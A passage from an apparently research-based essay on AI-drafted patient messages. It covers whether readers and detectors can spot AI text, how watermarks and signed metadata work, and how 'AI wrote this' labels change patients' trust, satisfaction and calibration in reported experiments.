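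A patient can compare a message with how her own doctor usually writes, which none of these experiments allowed. If her doctor usually sends two curt lines and now sends four warm paragraphs, she may well suspect that AI wrote them. This comparison only works if the doctor has written to her before, and it stops working once every message arrives in the new style.

### What people prefer when they don't know the source

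*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. Health professionals compared each doctor's answer with one from ChatGPT, without knowing which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

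One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor said it would probably be fine, advised always flushing out a chemical, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that need medical attention. All the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, although it left out Poison Control.

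Later researchers mostly found the same preference. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* and could combine the empathy ratings from four. They estimated the AI's advantage at 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply scored higher than about 85% of the doctors' replies.

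The direction of this result is more believable than its size. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and the results of the four used in the calculation vary more than chance would explain. Richter and colleagues list slightly different sets of four studies in their methods and results. The set in the results includes a study of bowel disease that found no difference in empathy, and leaving it out raises the advantage to about 1.25. All ten studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current models.

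There are exceptions. Krichevsky's evaluators preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, probably because the questions were hard, nearly all concerned particular patients, and GPT-3.5 often got the facts wrong. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, which Richter and colleagues include, evaluators found ChatGPT more empathetic but chose the physicians' answers most often, apparently because these were more useful.

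Patients' preferences are also a poor guide to whether advice is right. In a German study in the same review, physicians judged a small number of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but patients rated those answers highly too. The physicians found more harmful suggestions in the human experts' answers than in ChatGPT's. But patients who can't tell good advice from bad will follow whichever sounds better, which isn't enough for calibrated trust.

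People are warier when asked about chatbots directly. After the guessing task, Nov and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they could trust a health chatbot for different purposes. The average was 3.94 for matters like scheduling and insurance, 3.52 for preventive care, 2.90 for diagnosis and 2.89 for treatment. These ratings were for chatbots in general, not the ten answers. Participants who were good at spotting the chatbot did not trust chatbots any more or less than the others did.

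### Length and detail

ChatGPT's answers in the Reddit comparison averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. A longer answer has room for sympathy, an explanation, a warning and a next step, and evaluators may give credit for each. Doctors paid to write 200 words might have scored just as well, so we can't tell from the comparison whether ChatGPT was better at answering patients or whether the unpaid doctors on Reddit were in a hurry.

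Guo and colleagues tried to separate length from quality statistically and found that word count did not explain GPT-5.1's higher scores (4.37 out of 5, against 3.58 for the specialists). Among the specialists' answers, longer ones scored slightly lower for empathy. This is decent evidence that raters don't simply reward length. But most specialists wrote so little that the researchers had few long human answers to compare with GPT-5.1's, and a statistical adjustment can't make up for that shortage.

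Length also undermines the blinding, because raters who can spot AI text by its length may let their opinion of AI affect the score. Guo and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5.1's lead. The Swedish clinicians gave low marks to text they thought was written by AI, and if the diabetes specialists shared this bias, it would have lowered GPT-5.1's scores.

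The best way to prevent a difference in length is to tell the AI how long its answer should be, as Nov and colleagues did. But the unequal comparison may be realistic for patients, because a doctor with two minutes to reply may send a short message, while an LLM can draft 200 words in seconds.

### How often a suspicion is right

Suppose AI wrote 200 of the 1,000 messages in a patient portal, and a reader is right 65% of the time about both AI and human messages, as Nov's participants were. The reader correctly suspects 130 of the AI's messages (65% of 200) and wrongly suspects 280 of the human ones (35% of 800). People therefore wrote 280 of the 410 messages that the reader thinks AI wrote, or about two-thirds.

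The general formula is

share of suspicions that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*))

where *b* is the share of messages that AI wrote, *s* is the share of AI messages the reader recognises, and *h* is the share of human messages the reader recognises. Here it gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.28) = 0.32.

The reader's guess has some value: a message judged to be AI-written has a 32% chance of being so, up from 20% before the guess, and 88% of the messages judged to be human are. But someone who assumed that every message was human would be right about 80% of them, compared with 65% for the careful reader.

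How often a suspicion is right depends heavily on how common AI messages are. If AI wrote half of them, the same reader's suspicions would be right 65% of the time, and if it wrote 5%, only 9% of the time. If AI wrote 20% of messages, 25% of suspicions would be right at the urologists' rates. At that same share, a reader who was right 87.5% of the time about both kinds of message, like the diabetes specialists at their best, would still be wrong in more than a third of suspicions.

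### How detectors work

A detector is a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, describe the main clues. One is *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a language model rates the words. If the model gives each word a one-in-ten chance on average, the perplexity is 10. LLMs write by choosing likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Another clue is that people vary the length and structure of their sentences more than LLMs do. Some detectors instead learn the differences from thousands of examples of human and AI writing.

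Detection software gives each text a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the text to be flagged as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also wrongly flags more human writing. Medical writing could be hard to classify because a sentence like "Take one tablet twice a day with food" is predictable whether a person or an AI writes it.

Early detectors were inaccurate. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it within six months. If AI had written 20% of messages, people would have written 58% of those it flagged. Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications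 to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT, which people must have written. But they counted only the essays that GPTZero flagged as AI-written with high confidence, so they probably missed many that AI wrote in full or in part.

Evidence on medical text is less encouraging. In an orthopaedic test that Hack and colleagues cite, the reviewers and the commercial software failed almost completely. Cheng and colleagues tested three free detectors on the introductions to 30 pre-ChatGPT papers about healthcare simulation. They had GPT-4o edit each introduction lightly or heavily, write a new one from a list of its points, or write one from the title alone. The table gives the average percentage of the text that each detector attributed to AI.

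| Version of the text | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote all of it | 6.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| AI corrected spelling and punctuation | 20.2 | 24.8 | 3.0 |
| AI also edited grammar, structure and readability | 43.1 | 45.1 | 11.5 |
| AI wrote it from a person's points | 89.9 | 85.6 | 62.5 |
| AI wrote it from the title | 92.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 |

The detectors did far better than the five human raters, who chose among these five descriptions and were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the scores in the middle rows make detectors hard to use on doctors' messages. A doctor who asks a chatbot only to fix the spelling and punctuation gets a noticeably higher score on two of the three tools. Readers also can't tell from a score of 45% whether a doctor wrote the message and AI polished it or AI wrote it and the doctor changed a good deal. And a one-word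 correction like the one in the statin message, from "months" to "weeks", would hardly change the score.

A detector's error rate in one use is a poor guide to its error rate in another. Cheng and colleagues left GPTZero out of their study because it often took human text for AI in a small pilot, while Isley and colleagues found almost no false alarms with the same company's product. The version, the type of text and the strictness of the threshold may all have differed. Length also matters, because a short text gives a detector little to analyze. The admissions essays had 250 to 500 words and the introductions 500 to 600, while the doctor's message about the statin has 28.

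The language of a text affects detection even more. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports tests of public detectors on Kazakh. One detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages as AI-written and generally scored human text as more machine-like than AI text. A hospital using it to check leaflets for Kazakh-speaking patients would get more accurate results by reversing its classifications.

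Copying a whole text doesn't affect detection, because a detector needs only the words. Translation replaces all the words, so the detector analyzes the translator's word choices instead. If software translates a leaflet that a doctor wrote, a detector could flag it as AI-written even though all the advice came from the doctor.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

A *statistical watermark* is a pattern that an AI company deliberately puts into its model's choice of words, unlike the accidental traces that detectors look for. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before it picks each word, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The sorting changes with every word, so readers don't notice the pattern. Someone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green words. In text written by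 a person, about half the words are green, while in watermarked text it might be 70%.

The count is convincing only if there are enough words. In a 200-word message, a person would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above average, and chance would produce it less than once in ten million messages. About the same share of the 28-word message about the statin would be 20 green words. Chance would produce at least that many in roughly one message out of 56, so a hospital checking thousands of short messages would wrongly accuse many doctors. Medical text is also harder to mark, because the software can favour green words only where several words would do, and it can't replace "statin" or "six weeks" without changing the advice.

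If a doctor changes a few words in a long message, most of the watermark's pattern survives. A thorough rewrite by a person or another LLM usually destroys it, and so does translation in most watermark designs. Copying the text preserves the pattern, which is in the words, but a copied fragment may be too short to test. The company also has to add the watermark, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out.

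*Signed metadata* is a record attached to a file that states who or what produced it. The software computes a short code from the text, called a hash, which changes if even one letter does. It signs the hash and the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer issued this record for exactly this text. If the doctor changes "months" to "weeks", the hash no longer matches, so the editing software must add a new signed entry or the check will fail. A translation needs a new record for the same reason. The method fails when someone pastes the words into an email, because the record stays with the original file.

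Signed metadata could give patients more information about a portal message than a watermark or a detector could. For example, it could record that an LLM drafted the reply at 9:02 and that Dr Shah changed one word and sent it at 9:05. It couldn't show whether Dr Shah had compared the draft with the patient's record, and a signature proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true. Missing metadata or a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Laws that require companies to mark AI text can't solve this problem, because people who want to hide AI's role can remove the mark or use a model that never adds one.

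### What a false accusation would cost

Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 messages that its doctors typed themselves. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human text, which would be a good rate, it will label 100 of those messages as AI-written. One model in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* wrongly flagged 7.6% even after training on Kazakh, and at that rate the detector would mislabel 760 messages.

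Patients may think less of a doctor they suspect of using AI. The Swedish clinicians rated text 2.42 out of 5 on average for emotional empathy when they thought AI had written it and 4.12 when they thought an expert had. For scientific quality, the averages were 2.93 and 3.75. The clinicians couldn't tell the two apart, so many of the low marks went to real experts. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the low marks, since clinicians may have disliked a text first and then decided AI had written it. Isley and colleagues found a similar pattern among admissions staff, who gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and whether AI had written them. That makes it more likely that suspicion itself does some harm, but a randomised experiment would be better evidence.

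A doctor may also face a complaint or an inquiry at work, and if the clinic has told patients that its doctors write their own messages, accusing her of using AI amounts to accusing her of lying. This is hard to disprove, because the hospital's records can show that she didn't use its drafting tool, but not that she didn't copy the message from a chatbot on her phone. Earlier researchers found that detectors flag people writing in a second language more often, which could put some doctors at greater risk. Isley and colleagues found no such difference when they tested GPTZero on essays.

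Cheng and colleagues advise journal editors not to rely on detectors alone. Hospitals have more reason to be cautious, because the messages are shorter and a mistake could damage a doctor's relationship with her patient. A high score might justify asking the doctor how she wrote the message, but not telling the patient that AI wrote it.

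## Experiments that change only the named author

Researchers can test whether believing that AI wrote a text is enough to lower its ratings. They give everyone the same text and randomly tell some readers that a doctor wrote it and others that an AI did. Because the text is the same and the two groups are alike on average, any difference in their ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the label.

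### Separating the text from the label

Suppose 1,000 people read the message about the statin. For 500 of them it ends with "A doctor wrote this message", and for the other 500 with "AI wrote this message". If the first group rates it 4.1 out of 5 on average and the second rates it 3.9, naming AI instead of a doctor lowered the average rating by 0.2 points. The experiment can't show whether AI writes better messages than doctors, because everyone read the same one.

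A patient whose clinic is open about AI gets the AI's words and the AI label together. To predict her reaction, researchers need a *crossed* design. They take one reply by a doctor and one by an AI and attach each label to each reply, which makes four versions, two of them falsely labelled. The *text effect* is how much better the AI's reply does than the doctor's, averaged over the labels. The *label effect* is how much better the human label does than the AI label, averaged over the replies. The comparison that matters to an honest clinic is then a subtraction:

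lead of AI text labelled "AI" over human text labelled "human" = text effect − label effect

This is true of any four averages, because the scores of the two falsely labelled versions cancel out. A crossed design can also reveal an *interaction*, where the label matters more for one text than for the other. For example, an AI label might lower the scores of a clumsy reply but not those of a polished one.

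### The same advice under three labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) varied only the named author. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told a third of them that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had written them together.

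In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers on seven-point scales. Those who saw the physician label rated the answers 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than those who saw the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43) and 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic (0.12 to 0.42). Both differences are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the physician group would rate the answers more reliable than one from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

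Participants rated answers labeled as AI-written as less reliable and less warm, but just as easy to understand, so they weren't just marking down everything about a source they disliked.

The second experiment had 1,230 participants, who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They showed the same pattern and were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice if the label mentioned AI. In raw terms, the smallest reliable difference that Reis and colleagues report on a poster about the research was 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

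ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a physician had edited them, added information and checked them for accuracy. Only the label naming both a physician and an AI was therefore accurate. Participants rated answers with that label no higher than those with the AI label, even though a physician's review ought to make AI advice safer.

People mark down AI in other fields too. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI, mainly because others saw its use as less legitimate. It also cites work by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally under either label but thought less of the writer who had used AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults gave lower ratings to physicians described as using AI,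 so doctors may face the same reaction. But some Chinese and South Korean studies of automated journalism found higher ratings for articles with an AI label.

### What Duke's patients thought of labelled messages

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) used a crossed design on messages like those in a patient portal (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*). In late 2023, they surveyed a volunteer committee, made up almost entirely of Duke University Health System patients, that advises the North Carolina health system. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 took part.

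The researchers invented three patient questions: a request for a refill, a worry about a side effect, and a question about a scan that showed a possible cancer. Physicians answered each one as they normally would. GPT-3.5 did too, and two physicians checked its replies and changed very little. Each of the six replies appeared with a label naming a human, with a label naming a computer, and with no label, making 18 versions.

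According to the trial's registration record, Duke University's *DHL Survey on Generative AI for MyChart Messaging*, the researchers divided participants into six groups. Each group read three versions at different times, so that everyone covered all three questions and saw each kind of label once. The label was at the bottom of the message.

Respondents preferred the AI's replies, which scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for making the reader feel cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which probably explains part of the preference. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label (0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17).

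The table adds these effects together to show how satisfied readers would be with each kind of message, in points above or below a physician's reply labeled as human-written.

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A physician wrote it** | 0 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| **AI wrote it** | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.17 |

If a clinic labels every message truthfully, the AI's replies still come out 0.17 points ahead (0.30 − 0.13), so truthful labels reduced the AI's advantage by less than half. Allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, the remaining lead is probably between 0.06 and 0.28.

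Most hospitals, though, are choosing between an AI label and no label, rather than a false human one, so the relevant figure is the 0.09. Across all the messages, 81% of ratings indicated satisfaction when there was no label and 78% when the label named a computer. A hospital that omits the label for fear of upsetting patients is avoiding a very small drop in satisfaction.

However, the 0.09 is an average over both kinds of text, and the label might lower ratings of an AI's reply more than ratings of a physician's. Cavalier and colleagues found no interaction between author and label, but acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one. Each of the 18 versions got only about 180 ratings. If the label had lowered ratings by 0.1 points more for one kind of text than for the other, the study would probably not have detected the difference.

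The researchers had also expected readers to mind AI more when the subject was serious, but found no sign that the label mattered more for the possible cancer than for the refill. This result is surprising and worth testing again with patients who have had such a scan. The respondents were volunteers with a median age of 57, and four in five of those who reported their education had a degree, so they may be more tolerant of a hospital's experiments than most of its patients.

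### When the label outweighs the text

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers about as long as the professionals' to limit the AI's usual advantage in length. They used 75 questions about general health, symptoms and treatments, and two researchers compared each of GPT-4's answers with the professional's before including it. Participants rated their trust by agreeing or disagreeing with 13 statements on a five-point scale.

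| Who wrote the answer | Who the label named | Average trust online (142 people) | Average trust in the laboratory (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Professional | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Professional | AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4 | Professional | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

GPT-4's text raised trust and the AI label lowered it in both experiments, but by different amounts, so the experiments gave opposite results on whether people trust openly AI-written health advice more than professionals' advice. Online, the label lowered trust by 0.22 points and GPT-4's text raised it by only 0.08, so people trusted professionals' answers more by 0.14 when all answers were correctly labelled. In the laboratory, the label lowered trust by 0.13 and the text raised it by 0.23, so people trusted GPT-4's correctly labelled answers more by 0.11.

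The difference may be due to how the experiments were set up. Each online participant read answers by only one kind of author, while the labels changed from one answer to the next, which made the labels easier to compare than the writing. In the laboratory, each person read both kinds of text under both labels. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since 40 people is a small group.

A patient at home is more like the online participants, because she rarely sees both a doctor's reply and an AI's reply to the same question. If her clinic labels some messages and not others, she will notice the label. This is a reason to expect the label to matter more to her than it did in the laboratory.

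The trust scale also included a few statements about whether an answer was well organised and easy to read. GPT-4's answers may have scored higher on these statements without participants thinking the advice was more reliable. Participants described AI answers as simpler and better structured. The same statements probably make the label's effect look smaller than it is, because Reis and colleagues found that labels don't affect how clear people find a text.

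One participant wrote that an AI label made them read "more critically", which is what supporters of labelling hope for. Sun and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracking eye movements in the laboratory. Their main analysis found no clear effect of the label on how people read the answer, although in some comparisons people's eyes stopped at more places when the answer had an AI label. Skin temperature was slightly higher under the AI label, but the researchers interpret this as stress in one part of the paper and as calm in another, so it is hard to learn anything from it.

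AI doesn't always write the more persuasive text. Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, showed 294 people in Germany eight unlabelled arguments for getting a flu vaccine. Four came from German health institutions and four from an early version of ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked ordinary questions such as why they should get vaccinated. Participants found the institutions' arguments stronger and more correct. The AI's arguments tended to be shorter and less descriptive, which fits the suspicion that AI text is often more persuasive because it is longer. A clinic whose AI writes brief, plain replies might have no advantage to offset the label's negative effect.

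### What readers assume when there is no label

Duke's respondents were about as satisfied with unlabelled messages as with those that named a human author, and less satisfied with those labelled as written by AI. The simplest explanation is that they assumed a human had written the unlabelled messages, so only the AI label changed what they believed about the author.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If readers had thought an unlabelled message was equally likely to come from a human or an AI, their satisfaction should have been about halfway between the ratings for the two labels, or 0.065 points above the AI label. The researchers estimated a difference of 0.09, with a confidence interval that included both 0.065 and the full 0.13-point gap between the labels. They also didn't ask respondents who they thought had written the messages, so respondents may not have thought about it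 unless they saw a label.

Other evidence supports the simple explanation. In Shanghai, few people who read AI-written asthma advice recognised that AI had written it. Two of the six groups in the Duke study had seen a computer-labelled message before their unlabelled one, so they knew a computer might have written it. Overall, satisfaction with unlabelled messages was still close to satisfaction with human-labelled ones.

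The argument from honesty applies most clearly to a patient who assumes her doctor wrote the message. A patient who never wondered who wrote it has no false belief to correct, though she might still want to know.

Readers' assumptions will probably change. In Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025), Anand Chowdhury, one of the Duke researchers, predicted that patients may stop assuming a human author as they get used to AI. Unlabelled messages would then lose some of their appeal, and a truthful "Dr Shah wrote this herself" would matter more to patients than it did in 2023. Labels could have the opposite effect if clinics use them inconsistently, because a patient who has seen AI labels on some messages may conclude that a person wrote all the others.

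### Sharing the credit

AI-drafted messages usually have two authors, so a truthful label has to mention both. Beckmann and colleagues tested such a label in a second experiment, with 1,029 people. This time everyone read the same argument, which came from the health institutions and had done well in the earlier test. The label named ChatGPT, STIKO (the German government's expert committee on vaccination), or STIKO working with ChatGPT. A fourth group saw no label.

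Participants rated the argument strongest when it carried STIKO's name. It scored 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale with ChatGPT's name (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.62) and 0.25 lower with both names (0.03 to 0.47). It did not score significantly higher with both names than with ChatGPT's alone. Ratings of how correct the argument was followed the same order, although the paper prints identical figures for three of the differences, probably by mistake.

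Readers responded to the joint label much as the British and international samples of Reis and colleagues did. Adding an AI to a respected human source lowered people's opinion of the text to about what it was when only the AI was named. But people with high trust in STIKO found the argument stronger with the joint label than with ChatGPT's name alone. An expert's involvement seems to help only if the reader already trusts that expert. A doctor's involvement might therefore help with a patient who has known her for years, but none of the experiments tested this.

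The group that saw no label helps explain the 0.40-point gap between the STIKO and ChatGPT versions. The unlabelled argument scored 0.22 points above the ChatGPT version and about 0.18 below the STIKO version, though the second difference was not statistically significant for argument strength. So nearly half of the gap may come from the famous committee's name raising ratings rather than the ChatGPT label lowering them. The gap was larger among people who trusted STIKO more, but it did not vary with trust in AI. About half the participants had never used a tool like ChatGPT, so many may not have had a settled opinion of it.

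In a follow-up survey, 893 Duke patients ranked five statements by preference. Hospital staff had written the statements to disclose the use of AI while keeping patients comfortable. The shortest, "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", was the most popular, with 33% ranking it first. Cavalier and colleagues reported that Duke was adopting it.

One reason to be wary of this wording is that two-thirds of respondents preferred one of the other four. The wording also doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. It says that Dr T wrote the message, which overstates Dr T's role if an LLM wrote it and Dr T only pressed "send". Koko's "written in collaboration with kokobot" had a similar problem. Patients may have liked the statement partly because it gives so little information, and the survey didn't test whether they understood it.

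The researchers also did not measure how the popular wording affects satisfaction. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which people reacted better to "AI-assisted" than to "AI-generated", so a softer label may well lower satisfaction by less than 0.09 points. The two experiments with joint labels suggest that it would still lower it somewhat. Assuring people that humans will make the decisions may also help. Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which this assurance increased trust in a combination of humans and AI. "Dr Shah checked this against your record and decided what to advise" gives that assurance, as long as the statement is true.

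### How much the label matters beside the advice and the reader

Landrum and colleagues compared the label with other things that could affect a reader's trust. In July 2025 they told 1,502 American adults that health advice came from a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each person judged three conversations with invented patients, all attributed to the same source.

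Two of the conversations each had an expected version and a surprising one, both accurate. Someone trying to lower their cholesterol heard either that they should cut down on saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates. Someone with chest discomfort heard either that they should get emergency care or that, because other details made a heart attack unlikely, they should treat it as acid reflux.

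Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be chance, so describing an AI as a medical specialist did not clearly make its advice more credible.

Expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12. The paper says the message mattered more than its source, but the two affected credibility about equally, by 0.34 points for the advice and 0.32 to 0.40 for the label. The claim is better supported by participants' ratings, from 1 to 4, of whether the patient should follow the advice. Expected advice raised those ratings by 0.28 points, and the human nurse's name raised them by only 0.14 to 0.16.

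Surprise lowered credibility by 0.20 points in the conversation about cholesterol and by 0.48 in the one about chest pain, where the stakes were higher. Participants may have been cautious because mistaking a heart attack for indigestion could kill someone. But the result suggests that a clinic with surprising news should worry at least as much about explaining it as about the label. Surprise reduced the credibility of the nurse's advice about as much as the AI's.

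In the third conversation, about whether a woman should freeze her eggs, the researchers varied the political slant of the advice. Conservative-leaning advice, which put starting a family and natural conception first, scored 0.36 points lower for credibility than neutral advice, again about the size of the label effect. People did not see AI as less biased than a human nurse, although the researchers had expected them to.

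The table compares the effects in points on five-point scales. The scales measure different things, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

| Experiment | What people rated | Gain from a human label over an AI label | Gain from a change in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, UK sample | Reliability and empathy | 0.13 or more | Not tested |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction | 0.13 | 0.30 (AI's reply instead of a physician's) |
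| Sun and colleagues, online | Trust | 0.22 | 0.08 (GPT-4's answer instead of a professional's) |
| Sun and colleagues, laboratory | Trust | 0.13 | 0.23 (GPT-4's answer instead of a professional's) |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Argument strength | 0.40 | Not tested with labels |
| Landrum and colleagues | Credibility | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.34 (expected advice instead of surprising) |

Landrum and colleagues also measured readers' scepticism about medicine, using statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people thought the AI nurse more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse less well-meaning (−0.13). Scepticism had no clear relationship with opinions of ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that sceptics like a source that seems to have medical expertise but doesn't belong to the medical establishment.

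This effect is small, although they consider it their most important finding. In their breakdown, the label accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in how competent people thought the source was. The way scepticism changed the label's effect accounted for about 1%, and scepticism itself for less than 0.1%. Their regression implies that a reader one standard deviation more sceptical than average would still consider the human nurse more competent than the AI nurse, by about a third of a standard deviation. Readers would consider the two equally competent only if they were about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average, and fewer than one in a hundred would be that sceptical if scepticism follows a bell curve.

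That minority may still matter to public health, because people who distrust doctors are more likely to delay seeing one. They might more readily accept a message from an "AI nurse" than the same message from a person. But the finding was exploratory, and sceptics did not favour ChatGPT, the chatbot they are most likely to use.

### From ratings to real patients

All the patients in these experiments were invented. Participants judged advice for someone else or imagined that a message was for them. A real patient may care less about the label because she knows and trusts her doctor, or more because finding out that the doctor didn't write a kind message could hurt. We can't tell from the ratings which reaction is more common.

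Ratings of advice also don't measure whether people follow it. In Landrum's experiment, the average answer to whether the patient should take the advice was 3.36 out of 4 for the human nurse and 3.20 for the AI nurse. Both averages are well on the "yes" side, so the label may have changed how strongly people agreed more often than it changed whether they agreed.

Only Reis and colleagues recorded something that participants did. At the end of the UK experiment, people could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, not knowing that the link was fictitious. Among those who thought physicians had written the answers, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who thought AI had and 22.9% of those who thought both had. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 410 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of four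 or five percentage points. Saving a link is also a much smaller step than taking a tablet, and curiosity about a new AI tool may have offset some distrust.

The AI models were old even when the papers came out. Duke's patients read text from GPT-3.5, and Sun's participants read text from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Current models write differently, so the text effect may now be larger or smaller. The age of the models matters less for the label effect, which doesn't depend on who really wrote the words, but public attitudes may have changed. In Landrum's sample, 29% had never used generative AI, and people tend to get used to tools they use every week. However, Landrum's study was the most recent of the five and found one of the largest label effects, so there is no sign yet that familiarity is making the penalty disappear.

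Several researchers also excluded people who got the label wrong. Reis and colleagues removed 137 participants from their UK experiment because they couldn't correctly name the stated source at the end, and Beckmann and colleagues removed 130. Landrum and colleagues stopped such people partway through and deleted their answers, without reporting how many there were. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, for example if those who dislike AI remember an AI label better. The exclusions probably didn't create the effect, because the first experiment by Reis and colleagues had none and found differences of a similar size.

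Because of the exclusions, the results describe only readers who noticed the label, and many patients will never look at the last line of a portal message. If the label lowers scores by 0.2 points among patients who notice it, and only half do, the average drop across all patients is 0.1 points. A clinic might welcome the smaller drop, but the label doesn't inform the patients who miss it.

All five teams also used advice that came from experts or that someone had checked, so whenever an AI label lowered trust, it lowered trust in good advice. To test whether labels also protect patients from bad advice, researchers have to show people some, as Shekar and colleagues did in a labelling experiment with inaccurate AI answers.

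## Whether labels stop people following wrong advice

A label that makes a patient doubt every AI-written message equally may help or harm her, depending on how much of the advice is wrong. To find out whether a label improves decisions, researchers have to compare how often people follow right advice and wrong advice, with and without the label.

### A measure of calibrated trust

People can go wrong with advice in two ways. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* calls following wrong advice "overreliance" and rejecting right advice "underreliance". A single number captures both:

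calibration gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Calibration here is the percentage of correct advice a person follows minus the percentage of wrong advice they follow. Someone who follows all advice, or none, scores zero, while a perfect judge of advice scores 100 points. A label improves calibration only if it raises this score.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a label makes people ten points less likely to follow any of them.

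| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers followed | 80% | 70% |
| Share of wrong answers followed | 60% | 50% |
| **Calibration gap** | 20 points | 20 points |
| Right answers followed, out of 90 | 72 | 63 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 10 | 6 | 5 |

The label lowers people's trust but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For every wrong answer it stops people following, it also stops them following nine right ones. The label therefore does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good. That could be the case if the wrong answer was about chest pain and the right ones were about hand cream.

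As models improve, the same label stops people from following more right answers for every wrong one. The ratio is one to one if half of the 100 answers are right, and 99 to one if 99 are right.

The share of wrong answers also depends on the situation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within a day or two. Even a crude label might help such patients, but only if it made them doubt advice to wait without also making them doubt advice to go to the emergency department immediately.

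A good label might, for example, reduce the share of readers who follow wrong answers from 60% to 30%, but the share who follow right answers only from 80% to 78%. The label "AI wrote this" looks the same on right and wrong answers, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. It can increase the difference between the two shares only if it prompts readers to check the advice and they are able to.

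### Inaccurate answers from GPT-3

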